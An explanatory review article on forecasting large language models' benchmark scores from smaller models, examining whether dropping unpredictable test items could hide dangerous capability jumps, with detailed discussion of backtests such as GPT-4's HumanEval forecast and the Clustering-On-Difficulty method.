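# Do capability forecasts that leave out unpredictable test items hide dangerous jumps?

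## What a capability forecast predicts and what it could hide

A capability forecast is an estimate, made before an AI model exists, of how well it will do on a set of tasks. Developers of large language models want such estimates because a full-size training run costs too much to repeat. They use cheap models to make decisions about data and design, and want to know beforehand what the expensive one will be able to do. Safety teams want a reliable forecast because it would help them judge how large a model must be before it has dangerous abilities, as van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hinted Scaling Laws*.

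The usual measure of size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

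Researchers mostly measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks called items. GSM8K, for example, consists of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval of short Python programming tasks. Each attempt at an item is marked right or wrong. A model's output is partly random, so one attempt gives little information. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, sampled 100 answers to every item from each of their models and recorded the share that were right, called the pass rate. A measured pass rate of zero can mean that success was just too rare to show up. If a model's true chance of solving an item is one in a thousand, all 100 attempts will fail about nine times in ten.

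### From small models to the target

To forecast the benchmark score of a large model, the target model, a developer first trains a series of small models with increasing amounts of compute and tests them on the benchmark. The developer then fits a scaling curve, a formula that relates score to training compute, to those results and extends it to the target model's compute. Some researchers fit accuracy directly against compute, while others first predict an intermediate quantity and convert it into accuracy, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) explains. The extrapolation can span a factor of a thousand in compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues used Delphi, an open series of models at twelve levels of compute, to forecast the score of a 10²³ FLOP model from models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP.

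Most of the risk is in the last step. The formula that fits the small models must also hold for the large one, and nobody has data there yet. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) use the term "structural break" for when it fails because one function describes the lower part of the curve and another describes the upper part, and the change can't be predicted from results in the lower part.

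Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training, can usually be extrapolated well. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens of a test text. For a single token, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. As compute C increases, loss falls along a power law, L(C) = αC^(−β) + γ, where γ is the loss that remains however much compute is used.

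Loss is easier to forecast than a task score, partly because it reflects small improvements. If a model raises the probability of the right word from 1% to 2%, its loss goes down, though it would still get the answer wrong nearly every time. Loss is also an average over a very large number of tokens. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to weather, which is less predictable from day to day than when averaged over a season, and notes that any specific task is a tiny slice of what a model can produce.

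Schaeffer and colleagues used multiple-choice benchmarks to study why right-or-wrong scores are harder to predict from training compute than the log-probability of the correct answer. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they computed how strongly models' results on each item correlate with training compute. When the result was the log-probability of the correct answer, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75. When they rescaled the probabilities to count only the answer choices offered, that share fell to about 40%. Scoring each item as right or wrong lowered it further. These later measures also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the particular wrong answers offered, which change with scale too.

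A forecast of loss alone would avoid all this, but it would not predict capabilities. Xu and colleagues found smaller models beating larger ones on the benchmark C-Eval at the same training loss. Loss also leaves out whatever a developer adds after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point about reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. The effect can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

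OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, nonetheless sees loss as a good common measure of progress. In November 2026 he proposed it to other developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the values for OpenAI's own models. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That is a break in the trend over calendar time, but loss plotted against compute might show no break, and Raschka would still like to see that plot.

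Studies differ on how well task scores themselves can be forecast. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports, by contrast, that accuracy on several popular benchmarks scales predictably with the pretraining budget. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that ordinary logistic curves had an average error of 3.56% over 66 tasks. These results can be reconciled. Lourie and colleagues applied a strict test, whether each task followed one particular relation to loss, and a small average error leaves room for large errors on single tasks.

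### Why developers drop items

Forecasts are least reliable on hard benchmarks, because small models score close to zero on them and leave no trend to extrapolate. The Delphi models below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, but the 10²³ FLOP model scored 25.9%. In another trial, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, but the model scored 12%.

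Noise causes a different problem by making scores go up and down from one small model to the next, so the fitted slope is partly due to chance. *Signal and Noise* (2025) therefore uses a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio to predict how useful the benchmark will be for forecasting.

The two most awkward patterns for a forecast are emergence and inverse scaling. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extending the smaller models' results. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the most common definition in the academic literature. Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as models grow.

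A forecaster can leave such items out. The selection rule is the criterion for which benchmark items to keep and which to drop. The kept items, whose scores rise regularly with compute, form the predictable subset. Most dropped items are either never-solved items, on which every small model scored zero in all its attempts, or erratic items, whose scores fall, oscillate or show no trend as models grow. OpenAI dropped items in a similar way when it forecast GPT-4's programming score, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Xu and colleagues also drop items but add a fourth step, the map-back, which estimates the full test score from the score on the kept items. Fitting the map-back requires an anchor model, an existing large model with results on every item.

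Van Adrichem and colleagues list alternatives to dropping unpredictable items. Some forecasters replace right-or-wrong scores with the probability of the correct answer, which is informative even for weak models. Others sample each item until a model succeeds, which sometimes takes an intractable amount of compute. Dropping items takes little compute by comparison, and it seems sensible for planning a training run.

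Leaving out unpredictable items means that the forecaster stops watching items that may yet change. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, took eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse and tested them on models with up to five times more compute. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, six became U-shaped, with performance falling and then rising as models grew, and one showed ordinary improvement. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that on three of the U-shaped tasks the larger models still did worse than the small ones. Even so, a falling score among small models is weak evidence of how a much larger model will perform.

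### Three meanings of "discontinuity"

People who worry about sudden capabilities use "discontinuity" to mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

A jump can mean a sharp rise in the score on a single item or narrow task as compute increases. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got it right less than 1% of the time, a 13-billion-parameter model 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Such a rise counts as a jump whether or not anyone predicted it. Records of how scores on single items change as models grow are evidence about jumps in this sense.

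A large gap between a forecast and the result depends on the forecasting method as well as on the model. On GSM8K, a standard curve missed the largest Delphi model's score by 13 percentage points, while Van Adrichem and colleagues' method, starting from the same small models, came within 3. Here, a "jump" means a rise between the small models and the target that is much larger than the fitted trend implies, so the same rise can be a jump under one method but not another. Backtests, which check a forecast against a large model that a developer has since trained, measure gaps between forecasts and results. Experiments on unsolved items test whether better methods can close them.

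In a third meaning, a dangerous jump is the crossing of a danger threshold between two releases, where one model is below the line and its successor is above it. This doesn't require a steep curve. A score that climbs steadily from 45% to 55% crosses a threshold at 50%, and the longer a developer waits between releases, the bigger the step. A crossing also isn't always tied to a model that anyone can test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged in November 2026 that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of capability gains, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A document dated one day earlier gave the company's view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Test records of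 frontier models on hazardous tasks are relevant to this third meaning, as are the safety rules that set the thresholds.

### When dropping items would hide a danger

A hazardous item is one whose solution is evidence of a capability that could cause serious harm. School mathematics problems are not hazardous in this sense. A forecaster who drops some of them from GSM8K hides no danger by doing so; the forecast never addressed the matter. For dropped items to conceal a dangerous capability, three conditions have to hold:

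1. Hazardous items fall disproportionately among the dropped ones.
2. Their pass rates rise sharply between the largest small model and the target.
3. Neither the map-back nor a separate check catches the rise.

In symbols, the first condition is P(dropped | hazardous) > P(dropped | not hazardous). This is plausible because many dangerous tasks are hard and small models would score zero on them, but it need not hold. Guessing alone yields 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so a rule that drops never-solved items would tend to keep these questions, though a rule that drops items without a trend might well remove them. If hazardous items are no more likely to be dropped than harmless ones, the hazardous items that remain can still give some warning.

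The second condition matters because an item that neither the small models nor the target ever solves does not make the forecast less accurate. Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful abilities may appear in large models without any trace in smaller ones. But the sharp rises they document are in arithmetic, language understanding and programming, which they describe as fairly innocuous.

The third condition is plausible. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 10 of them hazardous, and the selection rule drops all 10. If the small models never solved those items and the target solves them 90% of the time, the full score rises by only 0.9 percentage points. Xu and colleagues' method is accurate, but its average error is 1.55%, which would hide a rise that small. Even a perfect map-back would give only an overall score, without showing which items had moved. A dedicated test for the dangerous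 ability could find the jump, but if the developer runs it only on the finished model, the warning comes after training, and a forecast is supposed to provide it before.

The effect would be systematic only if the three conditions generally held together across benchmarks, model families and selection rules. One forecast that missed one hazardous item would show only that the effect can happen. The conditions also conflict to some extent, because selection rules of this kind are most likely to drop the hardest items, which the target model is also least likely to solve.

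A direct test would follow a set of hazardous items through a selection rule and on to the trained target. No published study seems to have done this. Most of the existing pieces of evidence address only one or two of the conditions. Missing-data theory and records of single items address the first and second, and backtests with a map-back address the third. Hazard tests address whether hazardous items behave like the harmless ones that researchers usually study.

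## Backtests that dropped items and scored only the rest

Several groups have left out part of a benchmark, forecast a larger model's performance on the rest, and then checked the forecast against that model. Most of their errors are small. But those errors cover only the items the forecasters kept, so it matters how much they left out and whether anyone examined the omitted items afterwards.

### GPT-4 on HumanEval

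The best-known forecast of this kind dates from 2023 and concerns GPT-4, which current models left behind long ago. HumanEval has 164 problems, and OpenAI wanted to predict GPT-4's results on them from models with at most a thousandth of its training compute. It did not forecast the share of problems solved. It took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged those logarithms, and found that the average approximately followed a power law:

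−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = α × C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and E_P is the average over a set of problems P. As a made-up example, suppose k is 0.2 and a small model has a mean log pass rate of −2, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 14%. Increasing compute a thousandfold divides the mean log pass rate by about 4, to −0.5, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 60%.

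This formula can't include never-solved items, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and a single such item would make the average infinite. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in some large, unspecified number of attempts. That number strongly affects which problems are kept. A problem with a true pass rate of one in a thousand usually looks unsolved after 100 attempts, but 1,000 attempts will include a success about 63% of the time and 10,000 almost always. A forecaster can also keep more hard problems by removing the weakest models from the fit.

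OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training was complete. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, 9% of the benchmark, and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It plotted the results for the third-easiest bucket and called that forecast very accurate, but gave no figure for the error. It reported that the forecasts for the other buckets were almost as good, except for the easiest one, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. A forecast can therefore be wrong even for problems that easily meet the selection rule.

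There are no published results for the 15 hardest HumanEval problems. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval as a whole, but OpenAI gives no forecast of that score. Solving all 15 instead of none would change the overall score by nine percentage points.

OpenAI hypothesized that the power law holds for every problem in the benchmark. Even if it does, a rise in the pass rate could look like a jump. Suppose a small model's typical pass rate on the 15 problems was one in a million and k was 0.3. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the same smooth law would give a pass rate of about 18%. Yet anyone who had sampled the small model a few thousand times would almost certainly have seen only failures, and would have had no data from which to estimate α for those problems.

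The report's closest evidence on very hard programming problems comes from LeetCode, a site with coding exercises. GPT-3.5 solved none of 45 hard exercises and GPT-4 solved three, which is a modest change. On the 80 medium exercises, the count rose from 8 to 21. However, GPT-3.5 is a poor stand-in for the small models in the forecast, which had far less compute.

The same report gives an example of an erratic item, Hindsight Neglect, on which accuracy fell as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, and a model can go wrong by judging the bet by its outcome. A forecaster who dropped the task because of its downward trend would have made no prediction about it, and one who extended the trend would have wrongly predicted a further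 decline. OpenAI picked the task to illustrate the reversal, so the example doesn't show how often reversals happen.

### Seventeen tasks out of 46

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, left out much more. They started with 46 tasks from an existing evaluation suite and dropped 29 (63%), keeping the 17 on which at least one of their models with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 percentage points. The dropped tasks included MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, because their models scored close to chance on it. The rule needs only small models, so a forecaster can apply it before training the target model.

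The forecast has two steps. The first predicts loss from compute and from the ratio of training tokens to parameters. The second converts loss L into the average error rate over the tasks:

Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from fitting the curve to smaller models. When loss is high, the exponential term is close to zero and the error rate is near its upper limit, ε. As loss falls, the term grows and the error rate drops.

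Gadre and colleagues tested this on three models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on a different dataset. The table gives the relative error, which is the gap between the predicted and actual error rates divided by the actual error rate.

| Forecast of | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| HellaSwag | 80% | 26% | 82% |
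| ARC-Easy | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| OpenBookQA | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| LAMBADA | 15% | 14% | 17% |

The average score across tasks is easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, two of the three forecasts were off by about 80%. A forecast of the average can still be nearly perfect, because irregularities in single tasks partly cancel out in the average.

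OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, was dropped and HellaSwag was among the 17 tasks kept, but the forecast errors are much smaller for OpenBookQA. A likely reason is that scores hardly change on a task where models stay near chance, so a forecast of "hardly any change" is right until scores start to change.

In an appendix, Gadre and colleagues average over all 46 tasks, without the selection rule. The relative error for the 6.9-billion-parameter model is still below 3%. They also varied the cut-off for how far small models had to beat chance on a task. The error stayed below 10% until the cut-off reached about 35 points, and it rose sharply at 40. The forecast remained fairly stable even with 40 of the 46 tasks removed.

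The average was therefore predictable whether or not the 29 tasks were dropped. That counts in favour of the method, since the headline result does not depend on a convenient choice of tasks. But it also means that the average is very insensitive to a change in any one task. If a model went from chance to 50 points above chance on one of 46 tasks, the average would rise by 1.1 points.

The size of the largest model used for the forecast mattered more than the choice of tasks. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the relative error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. That model used about 1/24 of the target's compute. The next largest used less than 1/200, which is still a shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's factor of 1,000. The 0.05% error also looks partly lucky, since the error for RefinedWeb was 2.94%. Lourie and colleagues later re-examined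 the same 46 tasks and found that most did not improve predictably.

### Filtering by signal-to-noise ratio

A developer can also drop items for being noisy, whether or not small models can solve them. *Signal and Noise* makes this rule precise with a signal-to-noise ratio. Signal is the largest difference in score between any two models trained with similar compute, divided by their mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), again divided by the mean. A benchmark has a high ratio if scores differ much more between models than between one model's last few checkpoints.

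The main test of the signal-to-noise ratio used models of several sizes that researchers had trained on each of 25 datasets. The paper defines decision accuracy as the share of dataset pairs that the small models rank in the same order as models with about a billion parameters do. Across benchmarks, the ratio explained about 63% of the variance in decision accuracy. Forecasting error had a weaker link to noise. When the target was a 13-billion-parameter model, noise in its scores explained about 43% of the variance in error.

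The filter adds MMLU's subject tests one at a time, starting with the one that has the highest ratio. Keeping only 16 of the 57 subjects gave a higher ratio than the full test and improved decision accuracy by 2.6%, so the smaller test was better at ranking datasets. On AutoBencher, a benchmark generated by a language model, six subtasks were enough to improve decision accuracy by 5%. Noise in the target's scores also fell, but that is only indirect evidence of a better forecast and gives no information about the discarded subjects.

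Some of the discarded material may be flawed. An earlier audit found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, and 10 of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This is limited evidence, because about seven would overlap by chance.

Model developers use such filters. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of openly released models, the developers measured noise on the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model, so they didn't need to know the target model's noise in advance. They removed BoolQ, a yes-or-no benchmark, because models kept switching between favouring one answer and favouring the other. They also removed CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict a program's input or output, from the average because it was too noisy, although they considered this "a relevant and unique capability". The Hindi model project *Raising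 Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) kept six of ten benchmarks, partly because their scores rose steadily over training, a criterion that will tend to remove erratic items.

### Choosing a recipe and warning of a hazard

Dropping items is sound for choosing between training recipes. A developer with two candidate datasets trains a small model on each to predict which dataset will do better at full scale. If neither small model solves an item, both get the same score on it, so dropping it doesn't change the ranking. An erratic item can change the ranking, but often in ways that don't reflect the quality of the datasets. A mistake also does fairly little harm, since the developer ends up with a slightly worse dataset. *Signal and Noise* tested the filter on this task.

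For a hazard warning, the safety team instead wants to know how well the target will do on particular items, even if every small model scored the same on them. An item on which all small models score zero is useless for the ranking but might still be the one that matters for the warning.

The filter also disfavors abilities that models are only starting to acquire. Signal and noise are both divided by a mean score, so their ratio is roughly the spread between models divided by the fluctuation in one model's score. Suppose small models solve about 1% of a set of 100 items. Their scores can hardly differ by more than a point or two, and chance alone produces a standard deviation of about one point. The ratio will be low whether the items are defective or just too hard for now.

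The published ratios fit this. For models with a billion parameters, *Signal and Noise* gives a ratio of 27.9 for the trivia benchmark TriviaQA but only 1.2 for GSM8K and 2.0 for MBPP, a set of programming problems. A filter applied at that size would have discarded GSM8K, on which the largest Delphi model later did much better than the smaller ones. It would therefore have excluded a benchmark with a sharp rise, though not a dangerous one.

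A forecaster can keep the hard items by measuring bits-per-byte instead of marking answers right or wrong. Bits-per-byte is the negative log-probability a model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For GSM8K, this raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 and cut the error in forecasting the 13-billion-parameter model from 38.6% to 5.9%. For MBPP, the error fell from 23.6% to 1.0%. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) uses the measure on 19 tasks because it remains informative when models are near chance. But the forecasting error rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on a set of Jeopardy questions. Forecasters also still have to convert the predicted bits-per-byte into a pass rate before they can say whether the target model will solve the item.

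These studies don't prove that filtering weakens hazard warnings. They used ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and *Signal and Noise* limits its conclusions to ranking models and forecasting their scores. Hazardous abilities might improve along with scores on the kept items, which would then give enough warning. As an easy precaution, evaluators could remove a noisy test from the average but keep running it, as the Olmo developers did with CruxEval.

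### Results with and without the dropped material

Some recent studies drop no tasks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* kept all 12 of its benchmarks but left out of each fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. Its formula, −log(Q) = A/C^α, closely resembles OpenAI's, except that Q is accuracy on the whole benchmark. Because the logarithm is taken after averaging, an item that is never solved can be included as a zero. The average error was 2.0 points for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, and the largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K. The method cannot produce a forecast if every small model scores below the cut-off.

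*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a neural network to forecast each of its 66 tasks separately, with an average error of 1.99%. This answers the complaint that only averages are predictable, but the network is first given data from the early part of the training run it is forecasting, so a developer would get the warning during training, not before it.

Studies from 2026 that report results both with and without the dropped items are hard to find, and one that does is not about forecasts of scores. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, reanalysed published records of when models acquire various skills, to see whether skills that build on one another appear in a more consistent order than unrelated ones. One measure of the difference was +0.029 on the main set of tasks and +0.084 on an alternative set. After Wang removed six combined tasks with degenerate results, the figures were +0.040 and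 +0.044. Both stayed positive, but the first grew by more than a third and the second fell by almost half. The original estimates had wide uncertainty ranges that included zero, so the exact numbers don't matter much. Still, removing six tasks changed them by a large fraction, whereas removing 29 barely affected the average that Gadre and colleagues forecast.

Van Adrichem and colleagues leave two kinds of model family and benchmark combinations out of their main results: those in which every model scored zero, since forecasting them is trivial, and those in which every model scored above zero. This concentrates the test on the hard cases, where small models fail and larger ones begin to succeed. But the first exclusion depends on the target model's own score, so nobody can apply it before that model exists. It also removes the cases in which the correct forecast is that scores stay at zero,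 which would expose a method prone to false alarms. An appendix gives the results for all combinations.

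## A backtest that dropped items and then estimated the full score

OpenAI's results don't indicate whether the 15 HumanEval problems it set aside would have made a forecast of the full score inaccurate. The nearest thing to a test of whether estimating the full score from the remaining items catches a rise among the dropped ones is Clustering-On-Difficulty. Xu and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance presented this method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

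### Sorting items by difficulty

The method starts with eight small models, ranging from 122 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model attempts every item 100 times. The most recent batches of training data can raise or lower a model's results, so Xu and colleagues also run 100 attempts on the checkpoints just before and after it and average the three pass rates. An item's averages, listed in order of model size, form its difficulty vector. For example, models begin to solve an item with the vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.2, 0.4) at about a billion parameters.

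An appendix describes these vectors as nine-dimensional, although the paper lists only eight small models. If the ninth value came from the target, the forecast would be using the results it was meant to predict. The paper states that the target's results play no part in the clustering, so the ninth value may come from an unlisted small model, or "nine" may be an error.

The next step removes never-solved items. The extra checkpoints make these somewhat rarer. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving an item will fail all 300 attempts about three times in four, instead of nine times in ten. Xu and colleagues give two reasons for removing the rest. First, if left in, the clustering might group them with items that small models solve very rarely, which would lower the curve for those items. Second, a score of zero on small models does not imply zero on the target. Xu and colleagues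 write that for these items "we cannot estimate when emergence will occur".

A modified form of MeanShift then groups the remaining items into clusters with similar vectors. It looks for dense regions in the data and doesn't need the number of clusters to be set in advance. After each round, it releases any item too far from the centre of its cluster and dissolves clusters with too few items. The released items enter the next round, and the process stops when no cluster labels change. Items left without a cluster count as outliers, and the forecast drops them too.

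Benchmarks differ a lot in how many outliers they have. In an earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues reported that about 34% of items were outliers on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, but under 3% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### The curve and the filter

For each cluster, the method fits a curve to the small models' scores:

y(C) = g + (1 − g) × exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

Here y is the accuracy on the cluster, C is training compute and g is the score a model would get by guessing. The constants a and b control how accuracy rises with compute, and c sets the maximum accuracy.

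The exponential comes from converting loss into the probability of the correct answer, p = exp(−loss). If the loss on answers falls along the same kind of power law as the loss on ordinary text, then p = exp(−aC^(−b) − c). Correct guesses add (1 − p) × g, which gives the full formula.

In an invented example, a cluster has no guessing, c is 0.1, and aC^(−b) is 2 at the compute of the largest small model. Accuracy there is exp(−2.1), or 12%. If b is 0.3 and the target has 27 times as much compute, aC^(−b) falls to 0.74 and accuracy rises to 43%.

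This derivation works for a single item, but an average over dissimilar items breaks it. Take two items with pass rates of 90% and 0.1%. Their average pass rate is about 45%. But if one averages their losses first and then converts the result into a pass rate, the answer is 3%. Xu and colleagues show that the gap depends on how much the items vary, which is their reason for fitting clusters of similar items instead of whole benchmarks. (Their theorem states the correction using the mean and variance of the loss, whereas the proof derives it for pass rates. In either form it vanishes as the items become alike.)

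When all items in a cluster are identical and g and c are both zero, the formula becomes the power law that OpenAI used for GPT-4. In the earlier version of the paper, the final error with this power law was 8.9 percentage points on BBH and 4.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, compared with 1.8 and 1.4 with the full formula. Much of the difference comes from benchmarks on which small models score well above zero by guessing, and from items that no model answers reliably because they are ambiguous.

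A filter then keeps a cluster in the predictable subset if a is above 1, b is above 0.1 and c is at least 0 but below 1. A very small a or b means accuracy hardly grows with compute. A large c means a low ceiling on accuracy. Without guessing, the fitted accuracy levels off at exp(−c), so c < 1 means a ceiling above 37%.

The last condition matters for hidden jumps. Suppose small models solve a cluster of hard items about 1% of the time, with no visible trend. A curve with a very low ceiling fits those results well, and the filter drops the cluster. But a curve that stays near the floor for small models and climbs steeply for larger ones might fit just as well. The small models' scores can't show whether the cluster will stay at 1% or improve sharply in larger models. So the filter drops some items that small models have already solved a few times, as well as items they have never solved.

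The predictable subset contains 94% of MMLU-Pro items, 77% of MATH items and 53% of BBH items. The forecast drops the rest, which is roughly 700 items from MMLU-Pro, 1,150 from MATH and 3,100 from BBH.

The kinds of items dropped also differ between the benchmarks. Xu and colleagues sorted items by how well the 12-billion-parameter model did on them. On MATH, many of the dropped items were difficult, with scores near zero. On BBH, the method dropped about the same proportion at every level of difficulty, because BBH includes some erratic items on which more compute brings little improvement.

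### From the kept items to the full score

The forecast for the predictable subset is the average of the cluster forecasts, weighted by cluster size. To get from there to the full score, a forecaster has to estimate how well the target will do on the dropped items:

full score = s × k + (1 − s) × d

Here s is the share of items kept, k is accuracy on the kept items and d is accuracy on the dropped ones. The map-back plots each small model's score on the kept items against its score on the full benchmark, then fits a smooth, rising curve (a cubic smoothing spline) to these points. It uses the curve to convert the forecast for the kept items into a full score, without estimating d directly.

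The curve has to pass through (0,0) and (1,1). The earlier version of the paper justifies these end points by noting that a model with a full score of 0 or 1 must have the same score on the subset. That is true, but the map-back estimates the full score from the subset score, and a subset score of 0 or 1 doesn't guarantee the same full score. A model could solve every kept MATH item and none of the dropped ones, and score 77% overall. Forcing the curve through (1,1) assumes that a model that has mastered the kept items has also mastered the dropped ones. This is a reasonable guess for a mathematics benchmark, but it is a guess about the items for which the forecaster has no trend.

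The position of the bend in the curve matters too. While models fail on nearly all the dropped MATH items, the full score is about 0.77 times the score on the kept ones. The curve has to turn up towards (1,1) when models begin to solve the dropped items. A forecaster can't locate that bend from the scores of small models that have not reached it.

### The 70-billion-parameter test

The target model had about 70 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. Based on the listed model sizes and token counts, it used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 27 times as much as the largest of the small models. That ratio is close to the one in Gadre and colleagues' main test and much smaller than OpenAI's factor of 1,000.

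The backtest covered eight benchmarks with about 61,000 items in total. Besides those already mentioned, they include AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, and DROP, a test of reading comprehension. Xu and colleagues report that the mean error was 1.55 percentage points and that the largest error, 2.68 points, was on GSM8K.

Rival methods did worse. The simplest fits a single exponential curve to the small models' scores on the whole benchmark, without dropping any items. Its mean error was 3.10 points and its maximum was 6.00. A piecewise curve of joined power laws had a mean error of 5.17 points and missed BBH by 13.05. The earlier version of the paper also reports mean errors for two more methods: 5.02 points for OpenAI-style forecasting from pass rates, and 5.29 for predicting the loss and then converting it into a score.

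These are good results, and the method's worst case is particularly impressive, but there are some reasons to expect larger errors in a real forecast. OpenAI registered its predictions in advance, whereas the earlier version of Xu and colleagues' paper compares several formulas for the map-back by their error against the large model's real scores. On BBH, the error was 0.18 points with a fifth-degree polynomial, 1.77 with a fourth-degree one and 3.38 with a cubic. On MATH and MMLU-Pro, where the forecast drops fewer items, all the formulas gave nearly the same answer. The current version uses a spline and sets its smoothness by how well the curve fits, but a forecaster who must choose before the target exists could easily choose worse. Xu and colleagues list having seven adjustable settings as a weakness, but argue that the results are not very sensitive to them.

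### How much the forecast owes to the anchor

The map-back in the main result used one more point, from the anchor model, Qwen2-72B, an openly available Alibaba model almost exactly the target's size. It had reached the target's level of ability and scored higher than the target on six of the eight benchmarks, so the forecaster had a point on the curve close to where the target would land.

The table shows the errors in percentage points, with and without the anchor. For comparison, the last column shows the error of a cruder forecast, which predicts that the target will get the same score as Qwen2-72B. That error is calculated from the two models' published scores.

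| Benchmark | With anchor | Without anchor | Copying Qwen2-72B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.68 | 3.10 | 0.08 |
| MATH | 0.79 | 3.99 | 5.06 |
| BBH | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1.59 |
| TriviaQA | 1.97 | 2.38 | 3.57 |
| MBPP | 2.42 | 1.59 | 3.60 |
| AGIEval | 1.64 | 4.98 | 5.96 |
| DROP | 1.05 | 2.86 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 1.55 | 2.65 | 2.62 |

Without the anchor, the mean error rises to 2.65 points, and the error on MATH increases fivefold. The method's average advantage over the simplest alternative, which drops no items, falls to less than half a point, and that alternative does better on MATH, BBH and TriviaQA. The anchor slightly increased the error on MBPP and MMLU-Pro, although Xu and colleagues write that it consistently improves accuracy.

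Copying Qwen2-72B's scores would have been about as accurate as the unanchored method. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody could have known in advance that the two models would turn out so similar, but it shows how much information an anchor of the right size carries. The anchored method beats both alternatives by more than a point, so its accuracy doesn't come from the anchor alone.

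The change on MATH is the most informative about dropped items, which make up 23% of that benchmark. If the forecast for the kept items had been exact, the 3.99-point error in the full score without the anchor would mean that the map-back missed the average pass rate on the dropped items by 17 points. With the anchor, it would have missed by 3.4 points. These figures are rough because the forecast for the kept items was surely not exact. But in the earlier version of the paper, errors on the kept items were small, averaging about 1.2 points over the eight benchmarks. The full score in that version was off by 1.63 points with an anchor and 3.96 without one, so most of the unanchored error seems to have come from the map-back.

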